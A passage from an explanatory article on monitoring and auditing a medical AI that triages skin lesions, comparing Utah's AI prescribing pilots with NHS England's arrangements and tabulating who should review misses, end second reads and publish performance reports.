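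That may be enough for acne, which the company calls well understood and low risk. A patient whose cream doesn't work or causes a rash will notice and can message a physician through the app, but someone sent home with an early melanoma may notice nothing for a year.

A hospital could still copy the structure. Before each relaxation of the checks, Utah requires a result defined in advance and written approval from someone other than the company. NHS England's advice to drop the second read once there is "local confidence" includes neither requirement.

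### What a maker should not do alone

Regulators require makers to monitor their devices after launch. Thomas and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify what data to collect, how often, or how to analyse them. Their recommendations, which DERM's maker helped to write, supply much of this detail. They cover eight tasks and assign five to the maker alone. The last column of the table is an inference about who else should be involved.

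| Task | Responsible in the recommendations | Who else should be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Write and share the monitoring plan | Maker | Hospital approves it |
| Agree how to share data | Maker and hospital | Pathology laboratory |
| Agree how to review misses | Maker | Hospital |
| Agree when the second read can end | Maker | Hospital makes the decision |
| Search for returning patients | Maker, hospital or both | Cancer registry |
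| Review each miss | Maker | Dermatologists whom the maker doesn't pay |
| Publish performance reports | Maker | Independent statistician with access to the raw data |
| Keep a register of risks | Maker, hospital or both | Hospital's clinical safety officer |

Ending the second read is the clearest case. Every discharge without a second read makes the product more attractive to buyers, and the right time to end second reads depends on a cost ratio that is for the hospital and its patients to set. Reviewing misses is nearly as sensitive, since the panel decides whether a cancer counts against the program. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the second readers also worked with the maker. There is no evidence that this affected their decisions, and they overturned many discharges, but an outside reader would remove the doubt.

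*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using procurement and governance arrangements to divide the work explicitly between maker and hospital. It also suggests monitoring how often doctors override the program, which the recommendations for DERM don't list as a separate task. A sudden drop in overrides could mean that the program has improved or that doctors have stopped thinking about its answers, so the hospital would need to check a sample to find out which.

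Utah's experience supports including an outsider in the audit. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and the state has since begun an independent review. For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for state-vetted outside auditors, who can receive patient data without names to validate the company's statistics.

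Hospitals can do some of this work themselves. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them. Few hospitals have a team that can do this, and a hospital that builds its own programs has the same conflict of interest as any other maker.

The audit has to include the maker, which holds the largest pool of results. By early 2024, Skin Analytics had final diagnoses for about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS deployments and was sending its partners quarterly reports. For England, the best arrangement would probably be a regional audit team that gets the scores from the maker and the pathology results from the hospitals, and matches them itself. The South East's 18 trusts are introducing the same program under one contract period, so they could start with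 a shared list of discharged patients.
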